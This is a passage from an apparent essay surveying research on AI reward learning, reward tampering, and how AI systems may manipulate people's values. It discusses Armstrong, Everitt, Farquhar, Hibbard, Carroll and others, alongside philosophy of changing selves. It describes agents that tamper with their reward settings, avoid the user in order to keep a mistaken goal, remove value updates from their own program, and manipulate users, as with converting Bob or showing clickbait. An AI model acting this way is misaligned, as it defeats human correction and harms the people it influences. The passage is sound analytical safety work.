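Armstrong and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two properties. Given any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one, if necessary over a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every history. An agent would behave identically under either process. This seems to close the gap between the two properties, but the new reward functions can be strange. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the construction assigns 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D to the environment in which both parents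 would say "banker", although no parent in any environment recommended that reward function. It assigns an even mixture of the two careers to the environments in which the parents disagree. If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the first environment or in one where the father disagrees, and the average of the two reward functions is R_B, the same as under the original process.

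The theorem also applies to the chess player, so losing on purpose is the right thing to do under some uninfluenceable process. This means an AI may have the wrong target even if it can't influence that target.

### What the AI would have been told

Armstrong and colleagues describe a method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. A new AI told to maximize the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't affect what the envelope contains. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own reward function and put it in. But if the instruction refers to what the envelope *would have contained* in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The AI can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

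In general, the designers pick a fixed policy π and define the target by what the original process would have concluded under it:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The agent doesn't have to follow π. It only has to estimate what it would have learned if it had.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north and is worth 10 under R_B, while a stethoscope lies to the south and is worth 1 under R_D. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent gives the two reward functions equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the first parent's answer. For the counterfactual agent, the fixed policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its target is whatever she would say. They trained both agents by trial and error, running each setup 1,000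 times, and counted the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent expects | Learning process | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
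| Parents agree, even odds on each career | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer but can't adopt R_B until it asks her, so it wastes four moves on the trip. In the second case, both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids asking them, stays undecided and takes the money. This earns it 5 by its own mixed reward function and nothing by the correct one. In the third case, it asks the father because he is closer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

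That last result counts as a failure only because the experiment treats the mother as the authority. If the fixed policy had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the target, and the standard agent's true score would have been 5.2. The counterfactual method can't be used to decide which parent to trust, because someone has to decide that before applying it.

The method also makes it harder to correct mistakes later. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide a lot in advance, even what counts as "asking" and as "a parent".

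### Removing the causal path

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. Without such a chain, making the agent more capable won't give it a reason, but the presence of a chain doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason.

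Feedback tampering means interfering with the feedback that trains or updates the agent's reward function. The path to remove is

action → later reward function → reward

In their example, the designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get this corrected by visiting the user, but it can also change the reward settings itself. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets them to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

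One remedy is to have the agent score the whole future by its current reward function. This removes the arrow from later reward functions to the rewards it is planning for, but a longer path remains: action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward. An agent that expects to act on a different reward function later has a reason to preserve its current one, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also remove this path by having the agent plan as if its current reward function would govern all its future actions. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds.

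Another remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, makes reward depend on what the user really wants, which the agent can't affect, and treats the user's feedback only as evidence of it. The feedback can affect reward only through the agent's own later choices, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. They admit that this could include forcefully interrogating the user. The counterfactual method similarly prevents the agent's actions from affecting the reward function used for scoring.

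Direct learning also depends heavily on the designers' assumptions about how feedback relates to what people want. If those assumptions are wrong, an AI can misread people without manipulating anyone. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that people's feedback can reflect their beliefs about how the world works as well as what they want, and that standard methods can mistake a misconception for a preference. This matters especially for idealized values, because idealization is supposed to correct people's mistaken beliefs while keeping what they care about.

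*MONA* (2025) applies the same diagrams to an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of each action and the approval of an overseer who can look further ahead. This agent provably has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, unlike an ordinary agent, which has an incentive to control all of them. It would therefore gain nothing by slowly making users easier to please. But it still has an incentive to control its current approval, so it might try to win over the overseer immediately.

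Everitt and colleagues' results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This may be reasonable for a program on a secure computer, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that for a generalist AI, the computer that stores the rewards is part of the environment. The assumption is plainly false of human values, because what people value affects how they vote, what they buy and how they treat each other. An AI can therefore have a reason to change people's values in order to change what they do, even if this doesn't affect the scoring. In Charlie's case, the AI made him anxious about dehydration because he drinks more water when he is anxious about it.

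### Ignoring effects that run through people's minds

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove this kind of incentive as well. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. A path-specific objective gives an action credit only for effects that don't run through the delicate part. The agent evaluates action a as if the delicate variables, Z, would develop as they would have under some default action ā:

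score(a) = expected total reward if the agent takes a while Z takes the values it would have under ā

In the diagram, this removes the arrows into Z, both from the agent's actions and from the parts of the world that its actions affect. If Charlie's mind is the delicate part, the AI gains nothing by making him anxious, because it has to plan as if he stayed calm and drank his usual one unit. This approach wouldn't help Derek, the unhappy poet, because an AI that plans as if he will always be ambitious still has reason to encourage him to write.

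Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can get past only if the person is in the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. An AI with this objective would not deliberately make people easier to please, but it would take advantage if they became easier to please for other reasons.

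They also ran a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Without intervention, the system gradually favored predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift in tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but they didn't stop it. Even recommending articles at random caused some drift.

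An AI can therefore change people without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. This is somewhat reassuring for an AI that runs a news feed, but much less so for one that rebuilds a city.

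Their framework covers several other proposals, which differ mainly in the default. Freezing Z at its present value gives a snapshot, and letting it develop under a fixed policy gives the counterfactual method. In the town, a snapshot again favors the arts city. If the default is that the AI does nothing, the row for N applies, and the AI leaves the town alone.

### When to read people's values

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes an AI that builds a detailed model of the world, including the people in it. To evaluate a possible future, the AI lets the modeled people explore a simulation of that future, collects a score between 0 and 1 from each, and combines the scores. If it used the values people would have in that future, it could raise the score by altering people, so Hibbard has it use their present values. He also fixes the list of people in the present, so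 the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

But he thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving our old values while we changed, so his AI must read our values again periodically. This creates a dilemma in a later version of the design, where the AI learns the value of its actions from a record of past actions and the scores that followed.

The AI could score what followed each action by the values people held just before that action. It would then learn from the whole record how human values evolve, as Hibbard wants, but it would also have an incentive to modify people so that they give high scores. It could instead score the whole record by people's values at a single recent moment. It would then learn no connection between its actions and changes in human values. But its program keeps moving that moment forward, while the AI chooses its actions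 as if the moment were fixed. The next update can look like a mistake by the values the AI currently serves, so it may try to remove the updating from its program.

Hibbard has the AI read people's values just before each action, and adds a filter against actions that make people easier to please. For each past action, the AI scores everything that has happened since the action twice, first by people's values just before it and then by their values at a later moment n. Let δ(n) be the second score minus the first. Both scores are for the same events, so a positive δ(n) means that people have become easier to please. The strictest version of the filter requires δ(n) ≤ 0 at every later moment. Looser versions require only that the differences sum to zero or less, or that they show no upward trend. An action that fails the test gets a value of zero.

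In the town, the filter rejects the virtual worlds, as Hibbard would want. The original residents give them a 2 and the immersed residents give them a 9, so δ is +7. But the filter also rejects leaving the town alone, because the residents' score for that rises from 5 to 6 without any help from the AI. The arts city passes because its residents give it a 3, while the original residents gave it an 8. It is the only policy left, and it is also the only one that the people it produces rank last.

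In its strictest form, the filter would also reject any schooling that pupils come to value more than they did beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with Hibbard's hopes for education, which he considers a major reason human values evolve and expects advanced AI to provide more of. The filter detects that people have become more satisfied, but it can't distinguish manipulation from learning.

### What the designers must decide first

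Uninfluenceable learning requires a fact that determines the right values independently of what the AI does. When people's values depend on the AI's actions, there are several such facts, one for each row of the town's table. For instance, what the residents would want after a period in virtual worlds and ideal reflection doesn't depend on whether the AI actually gives them that experience.

An AI that always optimized for the values in the last row would be an uninfluenceable learner. It would put everyone into virtual worlds because people who had already been through it would approve, even though the original residents rank that outcome last. The definition rules out only an AI that optimizes for the row that matches whichever policy it carries out. Such an AI would choose its reward function by acting, as the child did by picking a parent. If the rows share a common scale, it would pick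 the virtual worlds for their score of 9.

The designers choose the row when they set each method's inputs or assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues' method requires a fixed policy. Everitt and colleagues assume a single intended task that doesn't change. Farquhar and colleagues' method requires a default action and a list of what is delicate, and they call drawing up that list a complicated ethical decision.

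Whichever row the designers choose, the AI will have to discount some real changes of mind. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction people actually make if they wouldn't have made it under the fixed policy. If the residents of the arts city ask for their old town back, the AI can treat their complaints as information about the city, but it will still judge the city by the values they would have held had they never lived there.

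## Letting later values decide

The residents of the arts city could fairly object to an AI that judges their city by values they no longer hold, since they live there. The natural alternative is for the AI to score each policy by the values, actual or idealized, that people have after the AI has acted.

One reason to let later values decide is that the people who hold them live with the result. Carroll and colleagues describe the intuition that only a person's current self should judge each moment, because that self is the one experiencing it. For example, if nobody who lives in a city likes it, it is little comfort to them that their former selves would have liked it.

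Later people may also have learned something. Yudkowsky thinks that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he doesn't assume they have stopped improving. He lists sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that might one day look like crimes. His comparison of America in 1800 and 2000 suggested that people can be horrified by what their descendants rightly regard as progress. He expects ordinary voting to replace coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in time, because as people become wiser, their actual decisions should come closer to what their idealized selves would decide.

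The comparison between 1800 and 2000 is persuasive partly because no single agent set out to produce people who would approve of the year 2000. But an AI judged by later values has a reason to produce people who will approve of the outcome.

### Serving what people want now

A more practical argument for deference concerns what happens when people change their minds. Builders who want an AI to do "what people want" could give it the particular goals people have during its training, or the goal of serving people's wants, whatever those turn out to be. Suppose most people today don't count the suffering of fish as a harm, but their grandchildren do. An AI with the particular goals would go on ignoring fish, while an AI that serves people's current wants would start to protect them.

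Mistakes are also easier to fix if the AI tracks what people want now. If the builders misunderstood what people wanted, or people misunderstood it themselves, the AI can adjust when they notice. It has some reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence of what they want now. An AI with fixed goals may resist, since it would judge that the people correcting it no longer want the right things.

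Both kinds of AI can have a reason to influence people, though. An AI with fixed goals benefits if people keep the values that led them to build it, while one that tracks present wants benefits if people come to want things that are easy to provide. If one set of values is easiest to satisfy, a capable AI that tries to maximize satisfaction will steer everyone toward it, so tracking present wants doesn't necessarily leave people freer.

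### Whose desires count in a single life

Philosophers have long argued about the same question for a single person. Bricker observed in *Prudence* (1980) that someone's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with her concept of it at another. Richard Brandt drew a skeptical conclusion from such changes. If a person's desires never changed, one could measure how good an outcome is for her by how well it satisfied them. Once they change, the instruction to satisfy her desires becomes what was later called normatively ambiguous, because it could refer to the desires she has now, the ones she will have when the outcome arrives, or all the desires she ever has.

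Brandt thought that past desires should count for nothing. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) quotes him as finding it strange for anyone to decide partly by what he wanted ten years ago. If Brandt is right, the case for deferring to people's later values is much stronger, because their starting values will be past desires by the time they live with what the AI has done. Some examples support him. The philosopher Richard Hare imagined a classics graduate who is offered a job as an engine driver, which he had wanted to be as a small boy. Few people would think the boyhood wish gives him much reason to accept.

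Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman suggests that earlier values should sometimes decide instead. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a young socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants who farm it and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He has seen other socialists lose their ideals with age, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he loses his ideals and asks her to. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release the other from it, so Parfit concludes that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man Anna made her promise to. The assistant that Alice told to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food is in a similar position to Anna.

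Pettigrew gives another reason to respect past desires: earlier selves often made sacrifices that benefit later ones. He compares them to a grandmother who put aside her painting and country walks to educate her granddaughter. After the grandmother's death, the young woman may reasonably let her grandmother's wishes tip the balance when deciding whether to go to university. This is a good argument for giving past desires some weight, but not a veto.

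### Judging each life from the inside

By contrast, Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, argues for judging a life by the attitudes of the person leading it. He imagines someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He argues that she should consider how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about a life she wasn't leading.

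Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, works this out with a grid much like the town's table, with a row for each possible self and a column for each possible life. He compares the scores on the diagonal, which are the ones that each life gets from the self who leads it. Suppose a woman could lead life A or life B:

| | Score for life A | Score for life B |
|---|---|---|
| Her self in life A | 0 | −2 |
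| Her self in life B | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer A whichever life she led. But she would feel indifferent about her life if she led A and glad of it if she led B, so Bykvist concludes that B is better for her, by 6 to 0.

Pettigrew has a simpler example with the same structure. A cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you are served lemon sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then you are served chocolate ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer chocolate to lemon, but the lemon menu is clearly better.

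Carroll and colleagues treat the same feature as a defect. They find that if an AI scores each moment by the person's values at that moment, it may reject a policy that is best by *every* set of values the person could have. Both assessments can be right, because Bykvist asks which life would be better for someone, while Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI should do to her. Even if the woman would enjoy B more, it is hard to accept that an AI should push her into it when every version of her would choose A.

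Like Alice's earlier and later selves, a person's possible selves may still disagree after idealization. Bykvist considers removing the disagreement by defining ideal desires as desires for whatever is objectively worth having. But then objective facts, rather than the person's desires, would determine what is good for her.

### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew's own proposal is to count past, present and future selves together. Leaving out uncertainty, the value of option a is a weighted average:

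U(a) = Σ α_i U_i(a)

Here U_i(a) is the score that the person's self at time i gives to the outcome of choosing a. The weights α_i add up to 1.

Aneri, one of Pettigrew's characters, is choosing between police work and a job as a conservation officer. Her past and present selves both give police work a 2 because it offers little room for self-direction. But police training would lead her to value conformity more, as research suggests it does for real recruits, and her future self would then give the work an 18. If she takes the conservation job, all three selves give it a 6. If the three selves are weighted equally, police work averages about 7.3 and conservation work 6. Police work scores higher whenever her future self gets more than a quarter of the total weight.

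Equal weights often favor changing one's values to suit the world over changing the world to suit one's values. Pettigrew worries about this and calls it the Stoic objection. With Aneri's numbers, someone in an oppressive society would do better to become fond of the oppression (2, 2 and 18) than to reduce it (6, 6 and 6). Pettigrew therefore suggests giving a future self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. Extreme preferences then count for less, so a future self can't prevail just by having them.

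This would reduce an AI's motive to transform people, since the approval of people it had drastically changed would count for little. But it would also discount real moral progress. The values of 2000 are far from those of 1800 and would get a low weight for that reason alone.

In the town example, the best policy depends on the weights. Let α be the weight of the residents that a policy produces, and 1 − α the weight of the starting residents. Leaving the town alone then scores 5 + α, the arts city scores 8 − 5α, and the virtual worlds score 2 + 7α. The arts city scores highest if α is less than one half, and the virtual worlds score highest if it is more. At exactly one half, all three policies score 5.5. A compromise between earlier and later residents therefore still requires deciding whose values matter more.

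Public policy has a similar difficulty. A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves people free to choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges on the condition that they make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well when people's judgment stays the same. An employee who always meant to save for retirement can be grateful that her employer enrolled her in a pension plan by default. But suppose employees in the plan come to value security, and employees outside it come to value spending money now. Both groups may then be happy with their employer's choice, so either default meets the standard. Sunstein acknowledges that when a nudge shapes people's later preferences, the standard may not identify a single best policy.

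### Why converting Bob pays

Carroll and colleagues define two objectives that defer to later values. The real-time objective scores each step by the values the person has at that step:

U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The final-reward objective scores every step by the values the person has at the end, θ_H:

U_FR = Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Both sums again run from t = 0 to H − 1.

In the conspiracy example, Bob assigns −100 to his first exposure and 100 to each later one. In his natural state, he also assigns 10 to each step in which the AI does nothing. The totals for the two policies are as follows.

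| Number of steps | AI does nothing (either objective) | AI always shows theories (real-time) | AI always shows theories (final reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 50 | 500 | 4,800 | 5,000 |

The real-time objective counts Bob's initial objection once, and the AI offsets it within three steps. The final-reward objective doesn't count it, because Bob ends up as a believer who rates even the first exposure at 100. Converting him is therefore worthwhile for the AI from the first step.

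These objectives resemble some that developers already use. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time is close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the final-reward objective to a standard way of training chatbots, in which people look back over finished answers and pick the better one. This training can reward a chatbot for winning people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

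Someone committed to the real-time objective could accept that the AI should convert Bob if his numbers are correct. This position requires adding up satisfaction over time and comparing it between Bob's two selves, and philosophers dispute both steps. Saying that Bob should have given the first exposure a much lower score if he objected so strongly doesn't help either. If natural Bob may lower his score until it blocks the conversion, believing Bob may respond by raising his own until the conversion goes ahead, and neither has a reason to stop adjusting.

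### The long-horizon theorem

Carroll and colleagues prove that this incentive is not peculiar to Bob. Their Theorem 1 covers a finite DR-MDP without chance events, in which the person has two possible states of mind. She starts in θ₁, a particular action by the AI moves her to θ₂, and she can't go back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an infinitely long run. Suppose there is a policy π for which

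r̄(π, s′, θ₂) − max r̄(π₁, s₀, θ₁) > ε

for some positive ε. Here s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the AI has changed her, and the maximum is taken over all policies π₁ that never change her. Then, if the horizon H is long enough, every optimal policy under the real-time objective makes her values develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing.

If an AI can keep a changed person even slightly more satisfied, on average, than it could ever keep the unchanged person, changing her eventually gives it a higher total score. Her objections before the change subtract a limited number of points, while the gain recurs at every step. If the change loses a million points and then adds one extra point per step, the AI's total is higher after a million steps. Bob's case doesn't meet the exact conditions, because he recovers if the AI stops, but the same reasoning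 applies. Over a long run, the AI averages nearly 100 points per step with Bob as a believer, and only 10 if it leaves him alone.

The theorem applies to good influence as well as bad, so it doesn't show that an AI with this objective will always do harm. But the condition doesn't depend on how the AI changes the person or whether she would have agreed to it.

In the town, the residents that each policy produces rate that policy. Leaving the town alone gets a 6, building the arts city gets a 3, and creating the virtual worlds gets a 9. A rule that defers to these later residents therefore chooses the virtual worlds, which the starting residents rank last.

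### Why a short horizon is no cure

Converting Bob increases reward under the real-time objective only at later steps, so one might build an AI that considers only the present step. Under the myopic objective, the AI chooses each action to maximize R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) alone. It won't convert Bob, because converting him gives −100 at that step and not converting him gives 10. More generally, an AI with a short horizon has no incentive to manipulate people in ways that increase its reward only after that horizon.

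But some influence brings an immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. She enjoys the clickbait more at first, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, and she enjoys them less from then on. A myopic system shows her clickbait because it ignores the later loss. A system that plans two steps ahead shows her news and then clickbait, since there is no later step for her disillusionment to affect. Here a longer horizon helps, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

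A short horizon also prevents an AI from planning slow influence that people would welcome, such as teaching them a difficult concept. And it doesn't help with the final-reward objective, under which the AI scores higher by converting Bob even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Which changes should count

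Few people who favor deferring to later values would want an AI to convert Bob. They can reply that later values have authority only if people came to hold them in the right way. Bykvist sets a condition of this kind by assuming that all the desires in his grid are rational, autonomous and authentic. His argument therefore supports the virtual worlds only if the residents' liking for them meets the same standard.

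Some apparent changes of value are easy to set aside because they aren't real changes. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always wanted to face death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew argues that Bill still has his old values and is only tempted to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist whose values do change. On a trip to the Vatican, she is deeply moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà*, returns to it every day, and comes to believe in God. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too asks for a priest. An assistant could use this distinction to respect Brenda's request while questioning Bill's, but it doesn't help with Bob, because his values really have changed.

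For cases like Bob's, the defenders need a test of how the change came about. The scores can't provide one, because they could be the same for a reluctant pupil who ends up grateful for reading lessons. Many people would favor the pupil's later values but Bob's values from before his conversion, and a rule based only on the scores can't give both answers.

The test can't simply be whether people approve of the change afterward, because Bob does. Nor can it be whether they would have approved beforehand, because then their starting values would decide after all. The defenders also have to explain what happens when a change fails the test. If the residents of the virtual worlds lose their authority because of how the AI influenced them, the AI has to disregard their score of 9. The defenders must then say whose score it should use instead, or whether it should rule the policy out altogether.

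Rousseau described a political version of this puzzle in *The Social Contract* (book II, chapter 7). A new people could appreciate good laws only if it already had the public spirit that comes from living under them, so, he wrote, the effect would have to become the cause. Rousseau's lawgiver can't win such people over by reasoning with them, so he attributes his laws to the gods. A powerful AI could instead impose its laws and wait, because people who grew up under them might sincerely approve of them even if the laws were bad.

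## Comparing with a world in which the AI does nothing

An AI can't imitate Rousseau's lawgiver if the approval it produces doesn't count. One way to exclude that approval is to judge the AI's actions by baseline values, the values people would have come to hold if it had done nothing. If N stands for doing nothing, as in the town example, the idealized version of this standard is E(m(N)). This standard stays the same whatever the AI does, because the AI's choice can't change what would have happened if it had done nothing.

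This standard lets values develop over time, unlike a snapshot of starting values. An AI launched in America in 1800 would judge the world of 1900 by what the Americans of 1900 would have thought without it, and the world of 2000 by what their descendants would have thought. Whatever they would have learned about slavery by then, without the AI's influence, would count, even if nobody in 1800 would have approved of the change.

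Carroll and colleagues express the idea in their DR-MDP model as the natural-shifts objective:

U_NS = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. At each step, the AI weights the score from each state of mind by how likely the person would have been to be in that state if the AI had always done nothing. Bob would not have become a conspiracy theorist if left alone, so the pleasure he would take in conspiracy theories after being converted adds nothing to the AI's score.

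But the AI may still have reasons to change people. If the AI had left Derek alone, he would have kept wanting to be a poet without writing any poetry. So his baseline values are the ambitious ones, and the AI pushes him into the life he hates, just as it did under his starting values. Similarly, if the system had shown the clickbait reader only ordinary news, she would never have become disillusioned, so it judges every piece of clickbait by the tastes of someone who still enjoys it.

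To rule out such influence, Carroll and colleagues also consider a constrained objective. The AI maximizes people's satisfaction by the values they hold at each step, but it may use only policies that satisfy

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

People's states of mind must develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This protects both Derek and the news reader, but it also forbids much ordinary help. An AI that cured a child's illness would break the constraint if she grew up wanting different things as a result. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

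### Estimating how tastes would have changed anyway

An AI that serves baseline values has to estimate them, because nobody can observe a world in which it did nothing. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tries to do this for systems that choose what to show people online. It proposes that, before deploying a new recommender, designers forecast how it would change users' tastes. A model learns from records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. It then estimates a user's tastes at the next step, simulates her choice from what the new recommender would offer, adds that choice to her history, and repeats.

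Ideally, the baseline would be the tastes a user would develop if she could take in all the available content and fully control how her preferences changed. No such users exist, so the researchers instead used a recommender that offers items at random. They call the resulting changes in taste "natural preference shifts".

They then trained recommenders on the equally weighted sum of three scores. The first measures how much the user values her chosen items by her tastes at the time, which is the engagement that ordinary systems maximize. The second and third measure the value of the same items by her initial tastes and by her natural tastes. The researchers describe this as hedging their bets about how to value a change in preferences.

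The experiments used simulated users, whose true tastes could be checked. These users tended to move toward tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users whose tastes fell in either of two regions also behaved more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. This gave a recommender that planned ahead a reason to move users' tastes into those regions. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated users, with training and scoring based on the users' true behavior.

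| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one small region. The users' eventual choices had negative value when judged by the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The penalty largely prevented this. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, although it was about 30 percent for the recommender that planned ahead.

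In practice, designers would have to train on the model's guesses about users. When Carroll and colleagues did this and then scored the results by the users' true tastes, the penalized system still did far better than the unpenalized one, with scores that summed to 15.52 against 3.36.

This is good evidence that such a penalty can work, but weaker evidence that natural tastes are the right standard. The researchers trained the penalized systems to maximize the sum in the last column, so they should have expected a high sum. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real people's tastes change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world. Even the random recommender shifted its users' tastes, toward the region opposite the one the other recommenders favored, because people also adapt to a stream of random items.

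### When the world without the AI goes wrong

Baseline values may be a poor guide if the world without the AI would go badly. Suppose that without the AI, people would accidentally bliss themselves out, a risk raised on Arbital, and that the AI could easily prevent it. If the blissed-out people would have been content, their values give the AI no reason to intervene and may even be a reason not to. Ideal reflection would help if they had merely forgotten what they were missing, but much less if the accident had removed their capacity to care about anything else. If humanity would have died out without the AI, there would be no baseline values to consult.

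People often want an AI to change them. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In their view, an AI with either the natural-shifts or the constrained objective loses the chance to help people improve their values beyond what would have happened without it. If a patient would have kept endorsing an unhealthy habit of thought without the chatbot, her baseline values endorse it too. The natural-shifts objective then gives the chatbot no credit if she later judges that she is better off without the habit, and the constrained objective forbids the chatbot from changing her mind at all.

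Doing nothing is also hard to define. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranked items by users' votes might show news by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content have the same problem. They have compared a platform's algorithm with a chronological feed, another algorithm, random recommendations, and having no platform at all. Each comparison can give a different answer about how much the algorithm influenced people.

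The ambiguity is worse when a society already depends on the AI. If an AI has run a town's water supply, schools and clinics for twenty years, "doing nothing" could mean shutting down tonight, carrying on with yesterday's routines, or never having existed. A sudden shutdown might leave the residents frightened and desperate for order. Carrying on would preserve whatever influence the AI already has. To work out what the residents would value if the AI had never existed, someone would have to infer how the town would have developed over those twenty years without it.

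Other AIs would also keep influencing people while this one did nothing. If ten AIs each serve the values people would have had without that particular AI, each baseline includes the influence of the other nine. Carroll and colleagues sensibly advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define, but an AI can't default to inaction until someone has defined it.

### Acting only when every set of values agrees

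Inaction can also serve as a yardstick without anyone having to choose whose values to use. On this approach, the AI may act only if the action is at least as good as inaction by every set of values that people might come to hold. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when R_θ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

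The set Θ includes every state of mind that some policy could bring about, even if π would not. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if no party would do better by staying out. Here the parties are the different people that one person could become.

Doing nothing always passes this test, because it is being compared with itself. To keep the AI from settling for inaction when it could do better, Carroll and colleagues also require the policy to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good by every θ and strictly better by at least one. Under their ParetoUD objective, the AI chooses a policy that meets both conditions.

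They give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI could persuade Taylor to become either, or do nothing. The cook that Taylor might become prefers cooking, and the teacher prefers teaching, so no policy is best by every set of values. But all of them, including the Taylor who can't decide, agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career. It doesn't have to compare the cook's satisfaction with the teacher's, because it only compares two scores from the same self.

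The objective doesn't determine which career to encourage, though. Carroll and colleagues let the AI break such ties arbitrarily, which in Taylor's case would mean choosing someone's career arbitrarily. They suggest that later work could look for fairer methods.

Pettigrew has proposed a similar test for nudges. He worries that people may approve of a nudge afterward only because it manipulated them, so his test requires their approval both before and after. Requiring approval beforehand keeps an AI from justifying a plan by manufacturing consent, while the later check rules out plans people would come to regret. Derek's ambitious self would agree to the AI's encouragement, but the unhappy poet would not, so the AI leaves Derek alone.

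Charlie fares worse. The plan that makes him anxious about dehydration passes the unanimity test because every version of him scores it at least as high as being left alone, but he ends up less satisfied than he started. Carroll and colleagues consider this result hard to assess. The test ensures that no set of values ranks the AI's policy below inaction, not that people will be more satisfied with their lives.

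### Why inaction so often wins

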